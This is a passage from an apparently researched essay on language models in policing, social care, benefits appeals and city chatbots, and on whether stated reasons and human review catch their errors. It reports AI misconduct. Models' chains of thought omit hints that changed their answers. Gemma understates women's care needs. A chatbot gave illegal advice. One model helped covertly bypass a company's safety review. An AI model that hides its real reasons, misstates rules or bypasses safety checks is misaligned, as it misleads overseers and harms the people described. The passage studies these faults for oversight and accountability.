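All three models are long out of date, so the figures do not show what current ones would recommend. Like the earlier experiment on predicting reoffending, this one tested a possible use and did not record actual calls to the police. Companies that sell home cameras already send their customers alerts, so a model developer could have foreseen that one of them might add advice about calling the police. The developer would see the videos only if they passed through its service, and it would not learn whether an officer came or what happened next.

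Not knowing how the models work matters more here than in the other police cases. The researchers could show that the neighbourhood affected the models' answers, but not whether the models were responding to the houses, the street or something else in the videos. Without knowing that, a developer would struggle to correct the pattern or predict where else it might appear. The developer could still have discovered the problem as the researchers did, using a collection of videos and two questions.

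## Social services: case notes, eligibility and advice

Social workers also spend much of their time writing about other people, and their records can stay with those people for decades. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, points out that reading a whole care file is often impractical, and that people have been harmed because a worker did not know about something in a file. Councils therefore have good reason to want a model that can write up a visit or summarise an old file.

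Benefit agencies are starting to use models to help decide who qualifies for a payment, and many kinds of public bodies use them to answer questions. A model's error in a case note may have no effect until somebody relies on it years later, while an error in a draft benefits decision can cost a claimant money as soon as an official signs it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman she can't claim, the mistake may leave no trace, because she never applies and so has no decision to appeal.

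### One note, two summaries

Suppose a social worker visits a widower of 81, a retired bus mechanic, and writes this note:

> Lives alone. Washes at the sink, has not managed the bath since his fall in March. Daughter cooks for him Monday to Friday. At weekends he "makes do" with toast. Left the gas on twice this month. Cheerful, says he is fine.

One model might condense it to "He cannot use the bath, has no proper meals at weekends and has left the gas on twice this month." Another might write, without stating anything false, "Despite a fall in March, he manages his own washing, has regular support from his daughter and is in good spirits, with some recent forgetfulness in the kitchen."

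The difference matters under English law, where an adult qualifies for care if an illness or impairment leaves them unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes and their wellbeing suffers significantly as a result. The outcomes include keeping clean, eating properly and using the home safely. A manager who read only the first summary could see possible problems with all three, while one who read only the second might see none and give the case the lowest priority.

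The social worker who made the visit would probably notice that "forgetfulness" had replaced the mention of gas in the summary, but a colleague who later takes over the case or answers the emergency line may have only the summary.

### The same notes about men and women

Rickman tested whether models make this kind of change more often for one sex. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, recorded by a London council between 2010 and 2020, and used Meta's Llama 3 to write a second version of each with only the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded descriptions that mentioned, for example, domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the sex would change the situation, and also discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. That left 617 pairs, about people with an average age of 82.5.

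Four models then summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Because the needs in each pair were identical, any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

| Terms counted in the summaries | Women's versions | Men's versions |
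|---|---|---|
| Gemma: physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Gemma: mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Gemma: "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| Gemma: "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| Gemma: "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Llama 3: physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Llama 3: mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. In one example, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Given the same facts about a woman, it wrote that she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

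The gap in health terms is small, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. The p-values make it look more certain than it is, because the test counts every word as independent evidence even though the words come from the same 617 notes. The results for single words are more reliable because Rickman also compared them within each document. About 400 invented case notes produced a similar pattern.

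Fabrication explains little of the difference. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases in total where a term appeared in a summary but not in the original. Gemma mostly left out or understated women's problems, so a council that checked its summaries only for invented diagnoses would have approved the model.

The study measured the summaries' wording, and nobody used them to decide anyone's care. Rickman thinks an in-person visit should correct some of the false impression but doubts it would correct all of it. Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other work, since another study found that it showed more gender bias when summarising Wikipedia material. Both 2024 models are small and now old.

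Summarising documents is one of the most common uses of a language model, so Google could have expected people to use Gemma for it. Google could not have seen a council doing so, because anyone can download Gemma and run it privately. Understanding how Gemma works internally might show why "Mrs" leads to gentler language, and could help Google correct it. A council can choose Llama 3 instead without that understanding, but it needs real case notes, a secure computer and someone who can run the test. Confidentiality makes this harder. Rickman had to keep the records on a secure machine with limited memory, and left out descriptions longer than 500 words partly for that reason.

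### Recording the visit

British councils increasingly use models to write case notes. In transcription tools, which work much like Draft One, a language model drafts the note from a recording of the conversation. Parker explains in *Transcribing trust* (2025) that general-purpose models have made these tools much more accurate and flexible than earlier ones. Eighty-five local authorities use such tools for social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian campaign group CARE that cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

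The Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, published that research in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their rights to social care. The social workers were enthusiastic and described less time spent on administration, better relationships with the people they visited and a better balance between work and home, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister when the project was launched, had said such tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project page.

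Social workers also described errors. Social Work Today reports that one tool's summary referred to suicidal ideation when the person had said nothing about it. A false entry like that could lead to an unwanted intervention, or count against a mother in a later dispute over her children. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers, reports that some social workers feared losing their professional voice in the notes. They also warned that recording can distress people who have had bad experiences of police interviews.

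How much time the tools save depends on how carefully social workers check the drafts. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that some spent minutes on this and others hours. Checking a note fully against a one-hour recording takes about an hour, which would use up most or all of the saving. In practice, social workers will usually check the note against memory, which works best on the day of the visit.

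Interviews with 39 people can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. The time savings are the social workers' own estimates, and the Manchester police trial showed that such estimates can be unreliable. The councils' own evaluations have not resolved these uncertainties. The Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. CASCAIDr notes that there is almost no evidence on whether the tools make decisions fairer, or on how people experience the records kept about them.

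The vendors built these tools for social workers, so they foresaw this use. A vendor that handles both the audio and the draft could in principle compare them, but it would not see how a council later acted on the note. An explanation of the model might show why the tool recorded talk of feeling low as suicidal ideation, if that is what happened. But the social worker was in the room and could correct the entry without that explanation.

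### The doll in the court report

The best-documented error in a child's case occurred in the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT in about September 2023 to help write a Children's Court report on a young child. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders, and the report was meant to help it decide on longer-term protection.

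The worker's report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Further on, it listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" the parents used to support the child's development. The worker's team manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The error did not change any decision about the child, according to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

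The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into polished paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had entered it, including names, partly because colleagues said they had seen the worker do so in demonstrations. Neither OVIC nor the department could check, because the department's logs recorded who had opened the ChatGPT website but not what they typed or what ChatGPT returned.

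OVIC attributed the passage about the doll to ChatGPT's failure to understand the context. That may be right, but without the prompt nobody can tell whether the worker included what the father did. If the prompt mentioned only toys in the child's bedroom, the output was roughly what the worker asked for. Either way, both the worker and the manager missed a contradiction in the finished report.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling and lavish praise, such as for a mother's "unwavering dedication". One document described mildew "creeping up the walls" of a family's bathrooms. A model asked to expand a note like "house very untidy" could easily invent such a detail, though nobody has established that this happened here. The figure of 100 is uncertain because the reviewers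 often could not tell ChatGPT's writing from the unit's generally poor work, and sometimes disagreed.

The department replied that the episode was isolated and denied that its staff's use of generative AI was "prolific". Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Some may have used it harmlessly, for translation or study, but only ten answered when the department emailed to ask.

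In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use ChatGPT or similar tools. The department also had to block 15 named tools, look out for new ones and keep these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The requirement to block the tools ended on 5 November 2026. The instruction to staff had no end date, and there appears to be no public statement of whether the department has kept the blocks.

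Victoria's general privacy rules still apply. In June 2026, OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* cited the case and warned that entering personal information into a public tool may break several of these rules. OVIC's separate guidance on tools that an organisation buys for its staff replaced its 2023 statement on Copilot.

OpenAI could have expected office workers to draft sensitive reports with ChatGPT. It was also better placed than the employer to see this happening, as is common when staff use a chatbot without approval. The department had good reason to read the conversation but couldn't, and OpenAI, which held it, had no particular reason to look. Insight into the model would probably not have stopped this report, because any attentive reader could see the contradiction in it.

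The rosy tone in many of the other documents, by contrast, may have come from training ChatGPT to please users. If so, a developer that understood this could have reduced the model's tendency to describe parents too kindly across thousands of cases. It could also have tested for the tendency by giving the model grim case notes and checking how cheerful the summaries were.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

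Nevada is using a Google model much closer to the decision. In 2024 the state's employment agency had more than 10,000 outstanding unemployment appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The agency had too few referees, the officials who hear appeals, to clear them quickly.

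Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that the agency holds each hearing by video and transcribes it. Google's system then compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. A referee checks the findings and the law before issuing a decision. According to Gizmodo, state officials said this could cut the time to write some decisions from several hours to five minutes. At three hours each, 10,000 decisions would take one person working full time about 17 years to write, compared with less than six months at five minutes each.

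Five minutes is not enough to read the evidence, though. An hour of speech comes to about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. A referee who held the hearing can compare the draft with what they remember, but any other referee would have to trust the system's account of the testimony.

Mistakes in a draft are difficult to correct after the referee signs it. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), an article from a Fordham University law journal, points out that a Nevada court reviewing the case cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own. If the signed draft misstates why a man left his job, the misstatement becomes a finding of fact that the court will normally respect. The article also cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time, but that research did not measure the error rate of Nevada's system.

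The agency had hoped to start in summer 2024, but the system was less accurate than the agency wanted. In March 2026 it was preparing to use the tool within weeks, according to Carson Now. By then it had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in operation. Its author objects that claimants may not know about it and cannot opt out.

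Google foresaw this use because it developed the system with the state. However, its contract denies it access to personal information in the appeals, according to Fortune, which limits what it can see of the system's use. This protects claimants' privacy but leaves the agency to find the errors. The agency can do so without understanding the model, by running the system on old appeals and comparing its recommendations with the referees' decisions. The delay suggests that the agency did measure accuracy and acted on the result. But old rulings are an imperfect standard. If referees were too harsh on people who resigned because of illness, a system that agreed with them would score well.

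Some agencies have kept models further from decisions. In a statement dated January 2026, Australia's Department of Social Services listed several AI tools that its staff use for tasks such as summarising documents and transcripts. It said it did not use AI to deal directly with the public or for activities that significantly affect individuals, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme had shown the harm that an automated benefits error can do. Still, an AI summary written for staff can influence a decision that nobody describes as automated.

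### Advice from a city chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023 using Microsoft's AI services, gave business owners advice but made no decisions. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had said landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Both practices are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot running with warnings about its answers. In January 2026, the month he took office, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he planned to scrap it.

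A chatbot for benefit claimants would usually work much like MyCity, though MyCity was not a welfare service. Software searches official web pages for passages that seem relevant and sends them with the user's question to a language model, which writes the answer. The answer can be wrong because the search found the wrong page, the page was out of date, or the model misread it.

Microsoft sells its services for this kind of product, so the use was no surprise. The city ran the chatbot and was in the best position to review its answers. Journalists exposed the mistakes by typing in questions whose answers they knew, and the city's lawyers could have done the same before the launch. A short test that included questions about vouchers and tips would have had a good chance of exposing these errors, but it would not have been enough to show that the chatbot was safe. Even if the chatbot had answered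 100 varied questions correctly, its true error rate could still plausibly have been as high as 3%.

If a landlord turns a tenant away because of such an answer, the tenant never sees the conversation. Claimants who ask about their own benefits can read the answers, but they are asking because they don't know the rules.

### Why few people report an error

Many people never read what their caseworker wrote about them. English councils must give adults a written record of their needs assessment, but people generally have to request the case notes behind it. People who are ill or have difficulty reading English may not know to ask. Researchers have also paid less attention to the people described in the notes than to staff. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes the public's views of these tools as "heavily underexplored".

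Even a person who reads the notes may not recognise the fault. The woman described as independent in Gemma's text might agree with every word. She could discover the bias only by seeing what the model would have produced for a man with the same needs, which nobody will show her. In Victoria, the mistake made the parents look better, so they had little reason to complain, and the child was too young to read the report.

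People who find a mistake may hesitate to challenge the service they rely on for meals, money or contact with their children. They may also struggle to find help. England has no tribunal for disputes about adult social care, so the bus mechanic would have to complain to the council that assessed him, then to an ombudsman, or find a lawyer. In Nevada, a claimant can go to court, but the rule protecting the referee's findings applies there.

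A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a tool works. Suppose that one person in five sees the note, half of those notice the mistake, and a quarter of those who notice it complain. The share of mistakes that lead to a complaint is then

1/5 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/40

and three complaints would correspond to about 120 mistakes.

From 10 December 2026, Australian law will require agencies and many businesses to say in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, according to IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land*. The rule covers generative AI, but it will help journalists and advice charities more than individual claimants, because a general policy does not show whether a model wrote a particular sentence in a person's file.

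A council could also check for mistakes without waiting for complaints. For one visit in fifty, it could send someone who had no part in the visit to read the note aloud to the person it describes and ask what is wrong or missing. The bus mechanic might still say he was fine, but his daughter would probably mention the gas.

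## Whether stated reasons and human review catch errors

The people a model's output describes rarely catch its mistakes, so employers, police forces and councils depend mainly on having the model state its reasons and having someone check the output before anyone acts on it. Neither safeguard requires anyone to understand how the model works internally, so if both worked well, the opacity of its internal workings would matter much less.

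### Planting an influence

A model's explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the reasoning also be sound and leave out no important cause. An explanation can be true without being faithful. Suppose the payroll clerk got a six because of her two-year gap, but the model wrote that she had never used the chain's payroll software. The manager could confirm that she had never used it and still not know why she got a six.

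Most tests of faithfulness examine the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers plant an influence in the prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose they ask a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with hints that point to different options, and 200 answers switch to the hinted option. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the faithfulness rate is

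50 / 200 = 25%

The other 800 questions don't count, because the hint did not change the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

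In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models with more direct hints, such as a statement that the answer was C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, the model's stated reasoning included an unfounded step that turned 0.8 into 4.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on plain factual questions asked in both directions, because few real prompts contain a planted answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and its stated reasoning compared the hemispheres. It wrongly answered no to the reversed question, on the grounds that places on different continents are not meaningfully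 south of each other. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

Those figures can't be compared directly with Chen's, although they look much better, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all the pairs, while Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed. A rate measured across all pairs can be low because the model is rarely swayed, even if its stated reasons omit the influence nearly every time it is.

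### Tests of newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave Chen's six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with public weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a personnel manager who reads only the final answer would usually miss the acknowledgement.

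Anthropic had said in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for these tests to be useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked this claim on thirty models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. Every Claude model it tested, including Claude Fable 5, still followed some hints, though the newer ones did so less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints more often than most models and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show only a summary of the reasoning, so the models may have mentioned some hints in text that outsiders cannot see.

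All these rates depend on how researchers judge whether a model acknowledged a hint, and they usually use another language model to do it. Redwood had two Claude models judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them far more faithful than the older Claude 3 Opus did. The older model's result was close to Chen's 39%. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. There is good evidence that models often omit real influences, but no single percentage is well supported.

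Developers publish too little to settle whether models' stated reasons are faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports. A council choosing between suppliers would therefore have little evidence to compare.

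### Reasons for hiring and lending decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications, which involve decisions about people, unlike exam questions. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggested factors that might affect the decision, so the researchers did not have to choose in advance which biases to look for. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and recorded the tested model's decisions. The researchers called a factor unmentioned if the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

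One sentence about an applicant's religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its stated reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the pairs of applications where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as too serious to overlook in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

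A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to object, because the debts were real and both views of them were defensible. The bias showed only when the researchers compared the two versions. In hiring, the unmentioned effects were about 3 to 5 points and mostly favoured women and Black candidates, as in other recent audits. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers. In many other cases, the models did cite the factor that affected their decisions.

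An organisation can also investigate a decision without relying on the model's explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour, guess the cause and edit the prompt to test the guess. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The labels "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model, which made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

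One investigation traced a model's help in covertly bypassing a company's safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each investigation cost about one or two dollars, and a recruitment vendor could test its own instructions in the same way. Three interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, did not help an AI agent predict which edits would change a model's behaviour.

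### What an imperfect reason is good for

A 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues concludes that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting a bad output than for certifying a good one. If the tool that sorted recruits for US immigration enforcement had written "experienced law enforcement officer: four years as a compliance officer", a reviewer could have rejected that classification at once. But if the explanation given for the payroll clerk doesn't mention her gap, the manager can't conclude that the gap made no difference.

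Redwood's results partly support this reply. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points, and that is when a reviewer most needs to know about it. Part of this difference may arise because a model given a correct hint can also write a valid argument for the answer, but a difference remained when the researchers counted any mention of the hint.

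Some stated reasons are also worth checking whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. If a draft ruling in Nevada states that a man resigned without telling his employer he was ill, the referee can check the transcript, and if the statement is false, the draft is wrong on that point. But checking each reason against the record won't reveal that the model accepts an excuse from some claimants and rejects the same excuse from others.

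### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

A written reason helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people in the United States who screened job candidates with help from a simulated AI. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him. The CVs indicated race through names and membership of student and community groups.

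Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, first without recommendations and then with three sets that differed in how far they favoured one group. The analysis covered 1,526 of these trials. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| The AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 49% | 41% |
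| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, participants' choices matched that rate closely. They resisted a little when it recommended only one group. Experience of hiring made no clear difference. Participants who took a test of their unconscious racial associations before screening were about 13% more likely to choose against stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

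The researchers conclude that human review as employers now use it will not stop a biased model. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, they argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for the same reason. One of them, Aylin Caliskan, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI".

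However, the experiment was a hard test of the reviewers because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Reviewers who used the AI to break a tie still chose suitable people, so the results do not show that reviewers would accept a model's recommendation of a worse candidate. Each reviewer also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to notice a moderate bias. A personnel manager who sees hundreds could notice one by keeping count. Still, real employers often choose between similar candidates, and a bias in those choices can shut many people out.

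The participants were also not professional recruiters. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 trials (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. They treated this as inattention, but a busy manager with a minute for each CV may not read much more carefully than these participants did.

Police supervisors may be no better at catching errors in text. In an experiment by Adams et al., supervisors approved AI-assisted reports as often as reports officers wrote themselves, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones less accurate.

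### Whether checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks argue that human review can't work as promised for many tasks, however careful the reviewer is. Their argument has four steps:

1. With a task-specific system, the reviewer does a different job from the system. A risk score comes with a known error rate, and the reviewer adds facts that the system lacks.
2. A general-purpose model that summarises evidence or assesses a case does the reviewer's own job.
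3. To find a mistake in that work, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out. Someone who knows it doesn't need the model, and someone who works it out has repeated the task.
4. An organisation can therefore save the time or have the safety, but it can't have both in full.

The third step is too strong, because checking work sometimes takes much less time than doing it. Suppose a social worker needs every mention of a fall in a 400-page care file, which would take four hours to read. A model returns 12 quotations, each linked to its page. Checking that each quotation is real and concerns the right person takes half a minute, or six minutes for all 12. The same kind of check would have caught the West Midlands report's reference to a football match that never took place.

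But the links can't reveal a thirteenth fall that the model missed. The social worker would have to read the file to rule that out. Finding what a model left out therefore takes longer than checking what it added, and omissions are a serious problem in summaries. A summary with a link behind every sentence could still play down women's needs, as summaries by Google's Gemma did.

Relins and Birks also overlook the time it takes to write down what a worker already knows. A social worker who has just visited a family can correct a draft from memory without repeating the visit, and the tool still saves some typing. This saves less time than vendors advertise, and the Manchester police trial found no clear saving.

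Their argument is strongest when reviewers have not read the documents or witnessed the events themselves. A manager who has only a summary of someone else's case file can judge whether the summary is clear and plausible, but not whether it is complete. Relins and Birks add that good prose makes this worse. Sound reasoning in a colleague's report is some guide to whether the conclusion is right, but a model can write a convincing case for a wrong conclusion.

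In experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results show that a reviewer shouldn't treat persuasive writing as a sign of accuracy. They don't show that a well-written case summary is less accurate than a clumsy one, because the experiments tested attempts to increase persuasiveness.

Relins and Birks doubt that an organisation can tell which outputs are important enough to check closely. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

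Software could instead direct reviewers to the drafts most likely to be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models this way to find mistakes in collections of logic problems, because checking every item by hand is reliable but takes too long. Case notes are harder to check because people can disagree about whether a summary is fair, whereas a sentence either matches a logical formula or doesn't. A filter would also give reviewers a reason to ignore the drafts it did not flag.

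### Six errors in a thousand drafts

In an invented example, a council's tool drafts 1,000 case notes in a month, and 20 contain an error serious enough to affect a decision. Reviewers catch 70% of those errors. The number of wrong notes that enter the record is then

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 6

If each check takes ten minutes, the reviewers spend about 167 hours to catch 14 errors, or about 12 hours per error. The six errors they miss are probably not a random selection, because reviewers will notice a note that says a widower turned into a frog but might miss one that wrongly says he "manages his own washing".

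Suppose the vendor then improves the tool so that only 10 drafts in 1,000 are wrong. The reviewers find fewer mistakes, grow used to approving drafts and catch only 40% of the errors, so six wrong notes still enter the record. The council would see a better tool and quicker reviews, and might not notice that the records were no more accurate.

A good enough filter could help. If it flagged 100 draft notes, including 18 of the original 20 wrong ones, reviewers could spend 100 minutes on each in the same 167 hours. If they caught all 18, only two wrong notes would get through.

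The council doesn't need to understand the model to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could add 50 drafts with known errors to their usual work and remove them before anyone files them. If reviewers caught 35, the council could estimate their catch rate at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Requiring someone to approve every draft wouldn't provide this estimate. The planted errors would need to include omissions as well as false statements, since reviewers probably miss omissions more often.

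### Whether people are any less opaque

The best objection to these concerns about models is that people are opaque too. A caseworker can't observe the brain processes that led to a decision, and may sincerely give a reason that had little influence on it. Barez and colleagues compare unfaithful chains of thought to human rationalisation. If organisations accept such explanations from their staff, it seems unfair to reject models for the same fault.

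Wilson's experiment supports this objection, because it happens to resemble a faithfulness test. The researchers introduced an influence, the AI's recommendations, and later asked participants how important those recommendations had been. Participants who said they were not important still shifted their choices by about 49 percentage points on average when the AI strongly favoured candidates against racial stereotypes, but by only about 4 points when it strongly favoured candidates in line with them. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations as a whole, not for each decision, but many of them seem to have been unaware of what had influenced them.

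This objection defeats any demand for perfect explanations from a model before it is used, since no caseworker could provide them. The fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work. If the council's staff used to write eight seriously wrong notes in every 1,000, the model's six would be an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that models are also easier to test than people.

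Questioning a person differs from questioning a model when the person knows something that is not on paper. A lawyer can ask a police officer where a man's hand was and how good the light was, and an officer who was there can answer from memory. If a model wrote the report from a transcript, its answers to follow-up questions add no first-hand evidence.

People also have long experience of judging one another's mistakes. A supervisor may know that one officer exaggerates and another gets careless at the end of a night shift. A model's guesses are much harder to recognize from its prose, because it can describe an invented football match as well as a real one. A model's bias can also affect decisions at every employer that uses it, while a prejudiced manager usually affects decisions at only one.

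Human review is also of little use if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. Without recommendations, Wilson's participants showed no significant racial preference, but after seeing biased ones, they largely reproduced the bias in their choices. The garden-centre manager could avoid some of this by scoring a sample of CVs before seeing the model's scores, then looking into every large disagreement. The sample would have to include CVs that the software normally hides, and the manager would have to read them in full.

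## Who answers for harm along the supply chain

Someone still has to answer for the result when a model's stated reasons don't reveal an error and a reviewer misses it. The developer whose model gave the payroll clerk a six could truthfully say it had never heard of the garden-centre chain. How far this excuses the developer depends on why it didn't know.

### When not knowing is an excuse

In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. The doctor means well and believes the treatment is safe, but would have known better if they had read the latest issue of a medical journal. If the doctor is to blame, the blame has to start with the failure to read the journal, because everything afterwards followed from a sincere belief.

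The clerk's case involves several kinds of ignorance, some more excusable than others. The developer could not reasonably have known that one manager would set the cut-off at seven. But it knew that employers might score applicants with its model, since developers' usage policies mention hiring. It could also have tested the model on some CVs to learn how it treats a two-year gap, and failing to do so is the closest match to the unread journal.

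How hard a developer should try to find out depends partly on the cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, suggested that it is negligent to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that testing and correcting how a model scores career gaps costs $20,000. There is a one in ten chance of a fault that would otherwise cost 500 people an interview, and each interview is worth $1,000 to the applicant. The expected loss is 0.1 × 500 × $1,000, or $50,000, so the developer should run the test.

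Running the same test for each of 5,000 conceivable uses would cost $100 million, and most of those tests would prevent little harm. A developer therefore has a fair excuse for not checking how its model would rank entries in a vegetable show, but a much weaker one for not checking how it performs in hiring, where the use is common and the potential harm is obvious.

A company can also choose not to know how its model is used. When OpenAI stopped requiring companies to register their applications in 2022, it gave up information it had been collecting. Such choices are not necessarily blameworthy, because registration was burdensome, and a developer that keeps no logs may be protecting people's privacy, as under Google's contract in Nevada. But a developer can ask a business customer what its product is for without seeing any CVs. If it avoids even that question because the answer might be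 awkward, it can't use its ignorance as an excuse. Ignorance also stops being an excuse for any developer once someone has told it about the fault.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen has argued that people are to blame for their ignorance much less often than we think. A doctor who skipped a journal, for example, may not have realised that this was wrong, and that mistake may have come from an earlier innocent one. Rosen thinks nobody is to blame unless the chain of mistakes began with someone knowingly doing wrong. This is a serious argument about personal guilt, but it matters less for companies, because a company can owe people a correction or compensation even if nobody in it is personally to blame.

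### Many hands

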